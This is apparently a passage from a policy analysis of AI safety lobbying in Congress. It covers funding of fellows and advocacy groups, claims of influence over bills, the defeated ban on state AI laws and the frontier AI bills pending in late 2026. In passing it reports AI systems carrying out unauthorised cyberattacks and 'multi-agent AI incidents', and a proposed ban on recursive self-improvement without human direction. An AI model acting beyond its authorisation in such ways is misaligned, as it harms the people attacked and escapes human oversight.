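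Not all of those lobbyists were working against the safety groups. Intuit, which makes tax software, had 51 of them, and the count included any lobbyist with even one mention of AI in a filing. Anthropic lobbied on AI safety standards and export controls, among other subjects.

Lobbying reports also leave out most of what the safety movement's donors have spent in Washington. Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for a first group of policy fellows, about six times as much as the Center's entire disclosed lobbying. By 2021 it had promised $97 million to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank. Open Philanthropy's sister organisation, the Open Philanthropy Action Fund, now lobbies directly. Legis1 found two reports from the fund for the second quarter of 2026, each for $110,000, but neither lists a subject, so the money may have had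 nothing to do with AI.

### Donor-funded fellows

The fellows became controversial in October 2023, when *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023) reported that Open Philanthropy's money was paying more than a dozen of them to work in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had effectively created the year before. A 1970 law allows nonprofits to pay the salaries of fellows in Congress.

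The placements were well suited to influencing AI law. Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the three senators who worked most closely with Schumer on AI, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing licences for advanced AI, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI.

Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Bordelon that fellows shouldn't work on subjects where their funder has policy interests. David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted "full disclosure of where these folks are coming from". Other critics argued that the fellows would draw attention away from harms AI was already causing, such as biased decisions and misinformation.

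Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the fellowship had no policy goals, didn't select people for their beliefs about long-term risk and didn't send them to particular offices. He didn't say how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy. Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, said the foundation had played no active part in choosing, training or placing fellows. Both pointed out that other organisations, including the American Association for the Advancement of Science, also pay for congressional fellows.

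The offices mostly said their own people were in charge. Young's office said its fellow did little work on AI, and an aide to the Senate Commerce Committee said its fellow had worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act. The committee later hired that fellow full-time. Blumenthal's office wouldn't say whether its fellow was working on the licensing plan.

Bordelon showed that one foundation's money had reached many of the offices writing AI policy, but not that any fellow had changed a bill to please the foundation. Still, Horizon's reply on selection isn't fully convincing. In a 2022 document, Open Philanthropy said the programme would consider applicants "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks". It also said it valued a range of ideologies and didn't expect a particular worldview, but a donor has little need to instruct fellows who already agree with it. Naming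 the original funder beside each fellow on the office's website would have answered much of the criticism with little effort.

The article's clearest example of influence involved Jeff Alstott, a researcher at the RAND think tank, rather than a fellow. In April 2023 he emailed outside policy groups a plan for licensing advanced AI and claimed to have shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties. He asked the groups to keep the plan off the public internet. Open Philanthropy gave RAND more than $15 million that spring for work on AI and biosecurity. RAND said that its funders couldn't influence its recommendations and that Alstott wanted secrecy because the plan was unfinished. Aides were therefore hearing about these risks from well-funded experts before the small groups had hired any lobbyists.

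Politico's *DC vs. Silicon Valley* quotes a critic who called the money for AI fellows and staff "overwhelmingly lopsided" in the movement's favour. That can be true even though companies spend hundreds of times as much on lobbying, because the companies were paying people to visit congressional offices, while the safety donors had funded experts who worked inside them.

### Were the lobbyists a smokescreen?

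In Bordelon's February 2024 article, critics of the lobbying groups called talk of extinction a "well-funded smokescreen" that would protect the leading AI companies from competition and draw attention away from job losses and discrimination. Nathan Calvin of the CAIS Action Fund replied that the risks of AI "remain neglected" and that the technology was outpacing them. His reply explained why CAIS was lobbying but didn't address whose interests the lobbying served.

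Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic and said he would put any profit back into philanthropy. Sam Altman had led a $50 million investment in Moskovitz's software company. Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president. Levine argued that rules for frontier models would burden the richest developers and spare small ones.

Critics answered that only rich companies could afford to comply with a licensing system. They have a point about future competitors, because a rule that applies only above a high threshold wouldn't affect today's start-ups but would make it more expensive for one of them to become a frontier developer. That is a reason to examine the rule's design, but it isn't evidence that its supporters secretly want a monopoly. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, had publicly opposed licensing in June 2023 because it "looks like picking winners".

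The Center for AI Policy is unlikely to be a front for the industry, since it asked for developers to be liable for severe harms and for a regulator to be able to halt their projects in an emergency. The Center says on its *About* page that it takes no money from companies that design or build AI, and that several of its main donors made their fortunes in the dot-com boom or at hedge funds. It doesn't name those donors, so outsiders can't check whether they hold shares in AI companies. It does name Jaan Tallinn, the Skype engineer who sponsored an organisation that gave it seed money. Tallinn was an early investor in Anthropic, as one of Green-Lowe's readers noted.

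The Center's closure is better evidence than any of these statements. The critics were right that the group depended on a few wealthy people, but those people let it close. Open Philanthropy, the donor at the centre of the criticism, refused to fund it in 2025. If the AI industry had set up the Center to protect itself, the industry could easily have covered $1.6 million a year.

*Once You See the Big Tech Bias*, a commentator's rebuttal of the February article, complained that companies were outspending the safety groups by at least 200 to one. The disclosures make a ratio of that size believable for lobbying spending. But the ratio doesn't rebut the charge about donors, because a small group can still have a hidden sponsor.

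### The attacks of 2026

By 2026 the critics were better funded. Pixel Envy's blog post *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* examines a New York Post article about AI "doomers" that drew on a report by the Bull Moose Project, a conservative group. According to the report, a network centred on Coefficient Giving had spent $5.9 billion and publicly pledged another $37.8 billion. More than $611 million had gone to political candidates, groups that don't disclose their donors and AI safety organisations, and 99.8 percent of the candidates were Democrats.

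The figures make the safety lobby look far bigger than it is. Coefficient Giving also funds global health and animal welfare, so its total spending is a poor measure of what it spends on AI. The $611 million combines election donations with grants, so it doesn't show how much went to groups that lobby Congress. The party split is more awkward for advocates who visit Republican offices, because an aide can repeat it in one sentence. But Republicans such as Josh Hawley and Nathaniel Moran were still pressing for AI safety bills in September 2026.

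The Post also quoted Nathan Leamer of Build American AI, who accused the doomers of ignoring the race with China, but it didn't report who funds his group. Build American AI belongs to Leading the Future, a political committee whose donors include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman. Its marketing agency offered social media influencers $5,000 a video to present Chinese AI as a threat. Politico reported in 2024 that the campaign against strict AI rules included the billionaire Charles Koch, so both sides had wealthy donors.

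The movement has since made criticism of its funding harder to dismiss. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports that Public First Action, a nonprofit that promotes AI safety and is tied to three election committees, took $20 million from Anthropic in 2026. One of those committees raised about $3.4 million in the second quarter, much of it from Anthropic's executives and employees. Even Transformer, an outlet sympathetic to AI safety, objects in *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* that Public First Action passes money to election committees without naming its individual donors.

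The election spending can reasonably be described as a fight between OpenAI and Anthropic over who gets to write the rules, which is how Pixel Envy treats the whole dispute. But that description doesn't fit PauseAI US or ControlAI, which want to stop Anthropic from building its most advanced systems. A busy aide may not distinguish them from a group with Anthropic's money, so they would do well to say who funds them before anyone asks.

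### What staff hold against a small, new group

Most of the evidence about the groups' reputation concerns reporters, not congressional aides. Green-Lowe says the press once portrayed AI safety advocacy as a "naive or corrupt pet project" of billionaires but later began to treat it as public-spirited. He credits the change to the Center's patient work with journalists and counts 46 news items featuring the Center. He believes aides who have read about the Center are more likely to agree to a meeting, but he gives no example of an aide who refused to meet because of the Center's donors.

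The aides he describes asked which part of the public the Center represented and whom it had consulted about its proposals. The Center lost credibility when it had nobody assigned to find out. That problem came from being small, and more donors would not have prevented it. In public, members have mostly objected to the substance, as Ted Lieu did in 2024.

The stories about donors may therefore have hurt the groups more with other donors than in Congress. The offices that Bordelon approached in 2023 defended their fellows, and the Center got most of its 406 meetings after the article came out.

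A new organisation can also hire people who already have relationships in Congress. *Lobbying Report* (2026), a filing for the second quarter of 2026 that mentions "uncontrolled superintelligence", names seven lobbyists. Two are former members of Congress, and the others have worked for politicians including the Republican Pat Fallon and the Democrat John Fetterman. Lobbyists like these can get their calls returned from their first day, but they are expensive, and if a group loses a donor and can no longer pay them, it loses their contacts too.

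A new group can offer independence in return. If Anthropic recommends compulsory audits, a sensible aide will wonder how the audits would affect Anthropic's competitors. The Center had no product to sell and could ask for rules that every developer disliked. Green-Lowe thought very few other organisations were able and willing to do this openly. No one has measured whether aides find such a group more credible, and they can only do so if they believe its account of its funding.

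### The fear of clumsy newcomers

Some of the strongest doubts about new groups came from people who shared their aims. Several of the people Wasil consulted before visiting Congress in 2023 were encouraging, but most weren't sure what to advise. In the dialogue by Orpheus and hath, Wasil describes a fear that "socially-inept and politically-incompetent newcomers" would damage existing work, and calls it genuine and reasonable. An aide who has sat through one rambling talk about the dangers of AI may not want to hear another, even from a better speaker.

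Wasil prepared for the risk by rehearsing with policymakers who would be blunt, reading histories of Congress and starting with lower-stakes meetings. But Wasil thought the field was too dismissive of new efforts, and that its caution had "slowed down new policy efforts considerably" and discouraged people from saying plainly what they believed. Wasil wanted experienced advocates to advise newcomers and explain exactly what could go wrong, instead of warning them off.

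The damage the cautious side feared would be hard to detect. Aides are polite to almost everyone, so a bad advocate could go on for months believing everything was fine. A lack of complaints is therefore only weak evidence that nobody did harm.

The harm from waiting is easier to see. Green-Lowe argues that Congress was alarmed enough to act in the spring of 2023, but the safety movement had neither a concrete proposal nor a lobbying network, and so wasted the chance. He probably overstates how close Congress was to passing a law, but the aides Wasil met that spring were eager for help, and more people could have provided it.

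Wasil's argument is stronger. Volunteers have been visiting offices for years, and nobody has published an example of a volunteer causing an office to refuse to see the next group. The mistakes on record, such as Torres's mislabelled briefings, are the kind that a little help from a colleague would prevent.

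## Has the work changed what Congress does?

By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law requiring companies to guard against catastrophe when they build frontier AI. The safety groups claim smaller results, including edits to bills that never passed and a clause in a defence act. The value of each result depends partly on how far it got from a first meeting towards becoming law.

A meeting only establishes contact. If a congressional aide later asks the group for advice, it has earned some trust. The group may then get an office to change the wording of a bill, or persuade a member to cosponsor one. To become law, the bill normally has to be approved by a committee, and then both chambers have to pass the same text and the president has to sign it. Advocates have the most influence over the early steps, which have no legal force on their own.

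| Claimed result | Who claims it | Furthest step reached | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offices asked for advice and for budget proposals | Center for AI Policy | Trust | No |
| Three offices accepted edits to their bills | Center for AI Policy | Bill text | No |
| About a dozen endorsements | Center for AI Policy | Public support for bills | Yes |
| A policy on AI in nuclear command | Encode | Law, December 2024 | The clause, but not Encode's part in it |
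| An event promoting two bills on sexual deepfakes | Encode | One law, and one bill that passed the Senate | The bills, but not the event's effect |
| Defeat of a ban on state AI laws | Encode and many others | Senate vote, July 2025 | The vote, but not each group's part in it |

### The Center for AI Policy's edits and proposals

The three sets of edits are the Center's best evidence that its meetings changed something. Green-Lowe says they included changes that would have given a safety office more power or kept its officials financially independent. The congressional offices involved belonged to fairly senior members with influence over AI policy. None of the bills passed, which he blames on an unusually unproductive Congress.

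That is a reasonable excuse, because the Congress that ended in January 2025 passed very little on any subject. But the edits changed only drafts, and since Green-Lowe won't name the offices, nobody else can compare the drafts before and after. Some of the wording could still become law, because members often reintroduce failed bills or fold them into larger ones, and edits that nobody objects to tend to stay in.

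The endorsements are easier to check but are weaker evidence of influence. Three sponsors quoted the Center in their press releases, and the House science committee linked to its endorsements of several bills. These offices evidently thought the Center's name would help, or at least do no harm. As the only listed endorser of the DNA-screening bill, which also didn't become law, the Center showed that it was willing to help when others weren't.

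The Center endorsed two candidates for Congress who had pledged to promote AI safety. One of them, the New Jersey Republican Tom Kean Jr., later wrote to the heads of AI companies with pointed questions about their voluntary security commitments. Green-Lowe says the letter echoed some of the language in the Center's candidate survey. Shared wording would be much better evidence of influence than the order of events, and anyone with both documents can check for it. But a letter is not legislation, and Kean may already have planned to ask the questions when he made the pledge.

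The fifteen proposals for the 2026 defence and spending bills are harder to trace. Several offices invited the Center to submit them, and Green-Lowe describes them only as AI safety measures. The Center laid off most of its staff in June 2025, shortly before the armed services committees wrote their versions of the defence bill.

The defence act that President Trump signed that December did tell the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on future AI, including systems that approach or reach artificial general intelligence. A safety group might have wanted this measure, which could have started as one of the Center's proposals, as another group's, or as an idea from committee staff. The Center could help settle the matter by publishing all fifteen texts. Because it wrote them itself, it could do so without naming any office.

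### Encode's results

Encode says it led a coalition that developed and passed "America's first policy governing the use of AI in nuclear weapons systems", a clause in the defence act for fiscal year 2025, which President Biden signed in December 2024. Calling it the first policy is an overstatement, because the Pentagon's 2022 review of nuclear policy had already promised to keep a human involved in every action critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The clause may well be the first such policy in a statute, and a statute is harder for a later administration to drop.

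Encode also didn't have to persuade Congress that the idea was sensible. Ted Lieu, Senator Edward Markey and others had introduced a bill in April 2023 to stop AI from launching nuclear weapons without meaningful human control. In November 2024, Biden and Xi Jinping publicly agreed that humans should make the decision to use nuclear weapons. Encode's coalition may still be why the clause went into that year's act rather than a later one. A quotation from the member who sponsored the clause, or a dated draft from the coalition with the same wording, would make that claim much stronger.

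The clause is a statement of policy about the government's own weapons. It doesn't require anything of AI companies, so it is a safety result but not a step towards regulating frontier AI.

On sexual deepfakes, Encode claims only that it held an event and advocated for the bills. The TAKE IT DOWN Act became law in May 2025 after the House passed it by 409 votes to 2. It had powerful sponsors in Cruz and Klobuchar, Melania Trump supported it, and victims campaigned for it. One event can't have made much difference to a vote that lopsided, although it could have helped the bill get a vote. The DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims sue, passed the Senate on 13 January 2026 but had gone no further by June, according to the law firm Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026).

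Encode's webpage presents "a selection" of its work, and any such list leaves out the failures. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) recall one failure in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*. In June 2023, they and Encode Justice wrote to Schumer to object to his plan for off-the-record meetings on AI, but he held the closed forums anyway. A group's list of wins could look the same whether it succeeded in one attempt out of two or one out of twenty.

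### The vote of 99 to 1

The biggest vote on the safety groups' side defeated a proposal to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws. The House had passed a ten-year version in May 2025 as a clause in Trump's tax and spending bill. Ted Cruz rewrote the clause for the Senate to tie it to federal broadband money. He then agreed on a five-year version with Marsha Blackburn, who wanted to protect Tennessee's musicians from voice cloning, but she withdrew her support. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause.

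The final count makes the opposition look far more united than it was. Cruz himself was one of the 99 senators who voted against the clause. Once the deal had collapsed, the clause was going to lose, and its supporters had little reason to vote for it. The real contest was over the votes of a handful of Republicans in the days before.

The opposition to the ban was also very broad. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors objected, as did trade unions, child-safety campaigners, the music industry and Steve Bannon. Anthropic's chief executive wrote against it in the *New York Times*. Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation also worked against it, but Republican senators had plenty of reasons to listen to their home-state governors first.

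Defeating the ten-year ban was easier for the groups than passing a safety law, since opponents need a proposal to fail only once. The defeat still mattered, because the ban would probably have stopped states from enforcing their laws aimed at developers of frontier AI. Three states had such laws by June 2026, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

Republicans tried again that autumn, at Trump's urging, to block state AI laws through the annual defence bill, but dropped the attempt in December 2025. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* quotes the Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, who called the measure "controversial" and said both sides were "kind of dug in". The article describes Americans for Responsible Innovation as a dominant group on one side of a $150 million lobbying fight over state laws. This is a more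 plausible case of safety money making a difference, because by then the lobbying on this question was large and organised. But the governors and attorneys general still opposed the measure too. Trump responded with an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court.

### The bills at the end of 2026

Congress has more serious proposals on frontier AI than it did even six months ago, and none of them has become law.

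| Proposal | Main sponsors | What it would do | Latest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Hawley, Blumenthal | Testing programme in the Energy Department | Referred to the Senate Commerce Committee |
| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte, Trahan | Audits, incident reports and risk plans for frontier developers | Introduced 23 July; Trahan released a revised outline on 19 November |
| Superintelligence ban | Sanders, Casar | Ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI | Unveiled 23 September |
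| SAFE AI Act | Beyer, Jacobs, Maloy | New regulator able to block dangerous models | Outline on 19 November, then a discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act | Schiff | Government approval before an advanced model's release | Introduced around the start of December |

In mid-September Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote on the Evaluation Act, Kennedy's bill or Sanders's ban. The next day Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, described the window for action before the election as "essentially shut". In the Senate talks that stalled that month, negotiators had been debating whether to make companies responsible for designing safe products, with a role for the federal courts (Rozen, 2026, *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*).

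Obernolte and Trahan's work has changed the most. Their June draft, the Great American AI Act, paired safety audits with a three-year override of state AI laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group complained the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI". LawAI, a legal research group, called it the best attempt so far at a federal framework for frontier AI but thought Congress shouldn't pass it without narrower limits on the states and stronger federal powers.

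In July the two sponsors turned the frontier AI part into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). The bill had five original cosponsors, and its requirements vary with the size of the developer. It aimed for uniform national standards instead of a patchwork of state ones (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). On 19 November Trahan issued a summary of an updated version, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service.

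On the same day, Congresswoman Sara Jacobs's office announced the SAFE AI Act in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, is one of the act's three sponsors.

In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) rate the SAFE and MONITOR Acts as the strongest and most comprehensive AI bills so far, and the revised FRONTIER Act as the least prescriptive of the three. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced AI, and would let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

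All these bills will lapse in early January, but their sponsors can reintroduce them in a friendlier Congress. Democrats won both chambers in November, and the two candidates to lead the Senate have been competing partly over AI. On 19 November, Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, wrote to both candidates to ask for a "day-one plan" that includes outside evaluation of AI models (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). He also wanted the Senate to consider a select committee on AI and a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems make themselves more capable without human direction.

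Chris Van Hollen, who is challenging Schumer for the leadership, replied with a plan to require independent evaluations and hold developers liable for the risks they create (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*). In 2025 Green-Lowe thought binding rules of any kind were at the edge of what Congress would discuss, but a candidate for Senate leader is now campaigning on compulsory evaluations.

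Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, where Democrats could hold as many as 56 seats by Hickenlooper's count. To pass one, they would need at least four Republicans and the signature of a president who has called the danger a hoax. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described Trump in September as still opposed to regulation. His administration has since moved closer to regulating. Hashim and colleagues say it already approves advanced models before release in practice, and that a White House task force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. If that continues, companies may face compulsory audits before Congress votes on requiring them.

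### Why credit is hard to assign

Suppose a bill has a 20 percent chance of passing without a group's help and a 22 percent chance with it. The group has added two percentage points, and its work is equally good whether the bill passes or fails. If the bill passes, there is only about a one in eleven chance that the group's help made the difference, though the group will probably claim credit for the whole law in its next fundraising email.

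Nobody can measure those two points directly, and the usual evidence is missing because offices keep advice confidential. They do so because a member wants voters to think of a bill as the member's own, and an aide who credits one lobbyist invites complaints from the others. Green-Lowe's silence about the three offices protects the relationships that made the edits possible, but it also leaves readers unable to tell an accurate claim from an exaggerated one.

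Several groups can also claim the same result. On 16 September 2026, the CAIS Action Fund, Encode, Consumer Reports, the Institute for Family Studies and many others signed a joint letter to the Senate, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). They asked for binding government standards, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further. The three bills that Hashim and colleagues compare in December are close to what they requested. If one passes, every signatory can say that Congress did what it asked.

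The groups and their opponents sometimes want the same thing. Encode says it advocated for Congress to put the government's AI Safety Institute on a permanent legal footing. In October 2024 Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Information Technology Industry Council organised a letter asking for this, which OpenAI and Anthropic signed. According to DLA Piper, the June 2026 draft incorporated a long-standing bipartisan bill that would do the same for the institute's successor. If that provision becomes law, it can't be counted as a victory for safety lobbyists over the industry.

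The June draft already included outside audits, so the Hugging Face break-in in July and Coxon's resignation in September can't be the reason they were included. Advocates have a better claim to have influenced that draft than to have influenced anything written in the autumn. But companies, academics and state legislatures had also been discussing audits for years.

The biggest change in the autumn was that the leading bills would no longer override state laws. The groups had asked for this in their September letter, but the election is a simpler explanation. Democrats had been much less willing than Republicans to override the states, and they no longer needed a Republican committee chair to advance a bill.

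Voters' concern about AI had also given members of Congress a political reason to support AI bills, even without lobbying. Hickok and Rotenberg cite exit polls in which more than half of midterm voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. That answer covers concerns about electricity bills as well as extinction. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91 percent of Americans wanted safety guardrails.

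The groups themselves give events much of the credit. In their September letter, they first cite the summer's "multi-agent AI incidents" and the whistleblowers. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026) also connects the Democrats' plans to the growth of AI and its unauthorised cyberattacks.

### Contacts as preparation for a crisis

Green-Lowe's main defence of the Center, which doesn't depend on any of these results, is that Congress acts on its own erratic schedule. It may do nothing for years, however well advocates present their case, and then change its mind after a "warning shot" or a national disaster. Members will then need a finished plan and people they trust to explain it, so he sees contacts made in a quiet year as useful preparation, even if no bill passes that year.

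A crisis can get laws passed, but not always, even when a plan is ready. Solender points to the Congress that followed the pandemic and the January 6 attack, which passed an infrastructure law, a semiconductor law and the first major gun safety law in decades. The gun law passed about a month after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas. But in April 2013, four months after the Sandy Hook school shooting, a proposal for wider background checks fell short of the 60 votes it needed in the Senate, even though supporters had a bipartisan plan and a large lobby.

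The objection to this defence is that almost nothing could count against it. If no crisis has come, advocates can say the contacts will be useful when one does, and if Congress does nothing in a crisis, they can say it wasn't big enough. A donor who accepts both answers can't tell a good lobbying group from a bad one. Groups also lose contacts when aides leave. If a quarter of the relevant aides left their jobs each year, only about 42 percent of those a group met in 2023 would still be there three years later.

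Green-Lowe made one testable prediction, that the legislative directors and committee counsels who already asked the Center for advice would ask again after a warning shot. The break-in came about a year after the Center had laid off most of its staff, so the prediction was never properly tested. Contacts built before a crisis are useful only if the group survives until then, which is a reason for donors to fund such a group for several years or not at all.

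The Center's plan may still be influencing bills even though its staff are gone. The newest bills have much the same structure as the model bill the Center published in April 2024. But the resemblance could instead come from Sam Altman's suggestion of a licensing agency to the Senate in May 2023, or from the one-page framework Hawley and Blumenthal published that September.

Unusual details shared by the two bills would be stronger evidence of influence. The Center's bill would have made wholesalers report sales of 100 or more specialised AI chips in a quarter. It would also have let groups of people sue over an AI disaster once they had suffered at least $1 billion in damage. If the MONITOR Act contained the same numbers, the match would be unlikely to be a coincidence.

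A group that wants to test the argument should write down its predictions before the next crisis. It could list 80 offices it would like to meet and, if it has time for only 40, choose them at random. It would give an outside auditor the list, its draft legislation, a definition of a crisis and a forecast of how many offices will ask for help within 60 days of one. If 16 of the 40 offices it had met asked for help afterwards, and only six of the others did, the meetings would have led to about ten extra requests. If six asked in each half, the meetings would have led to no extra requests. The auditor could then compare the group's draft with any bills those offices introduced.

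Groups that were already lobbying before July 2026 can make a rougher comparison now. Their emails and calendars show which offices sent them requests in the ten weeks after the break-in, and which of those offices they had already met. The offices they had met were probably already more interested in AI, so the comparison would overstate the effect of the meetings. If most of the requests still came from offices the groups had never met, that could suggest the meetings had little effect.
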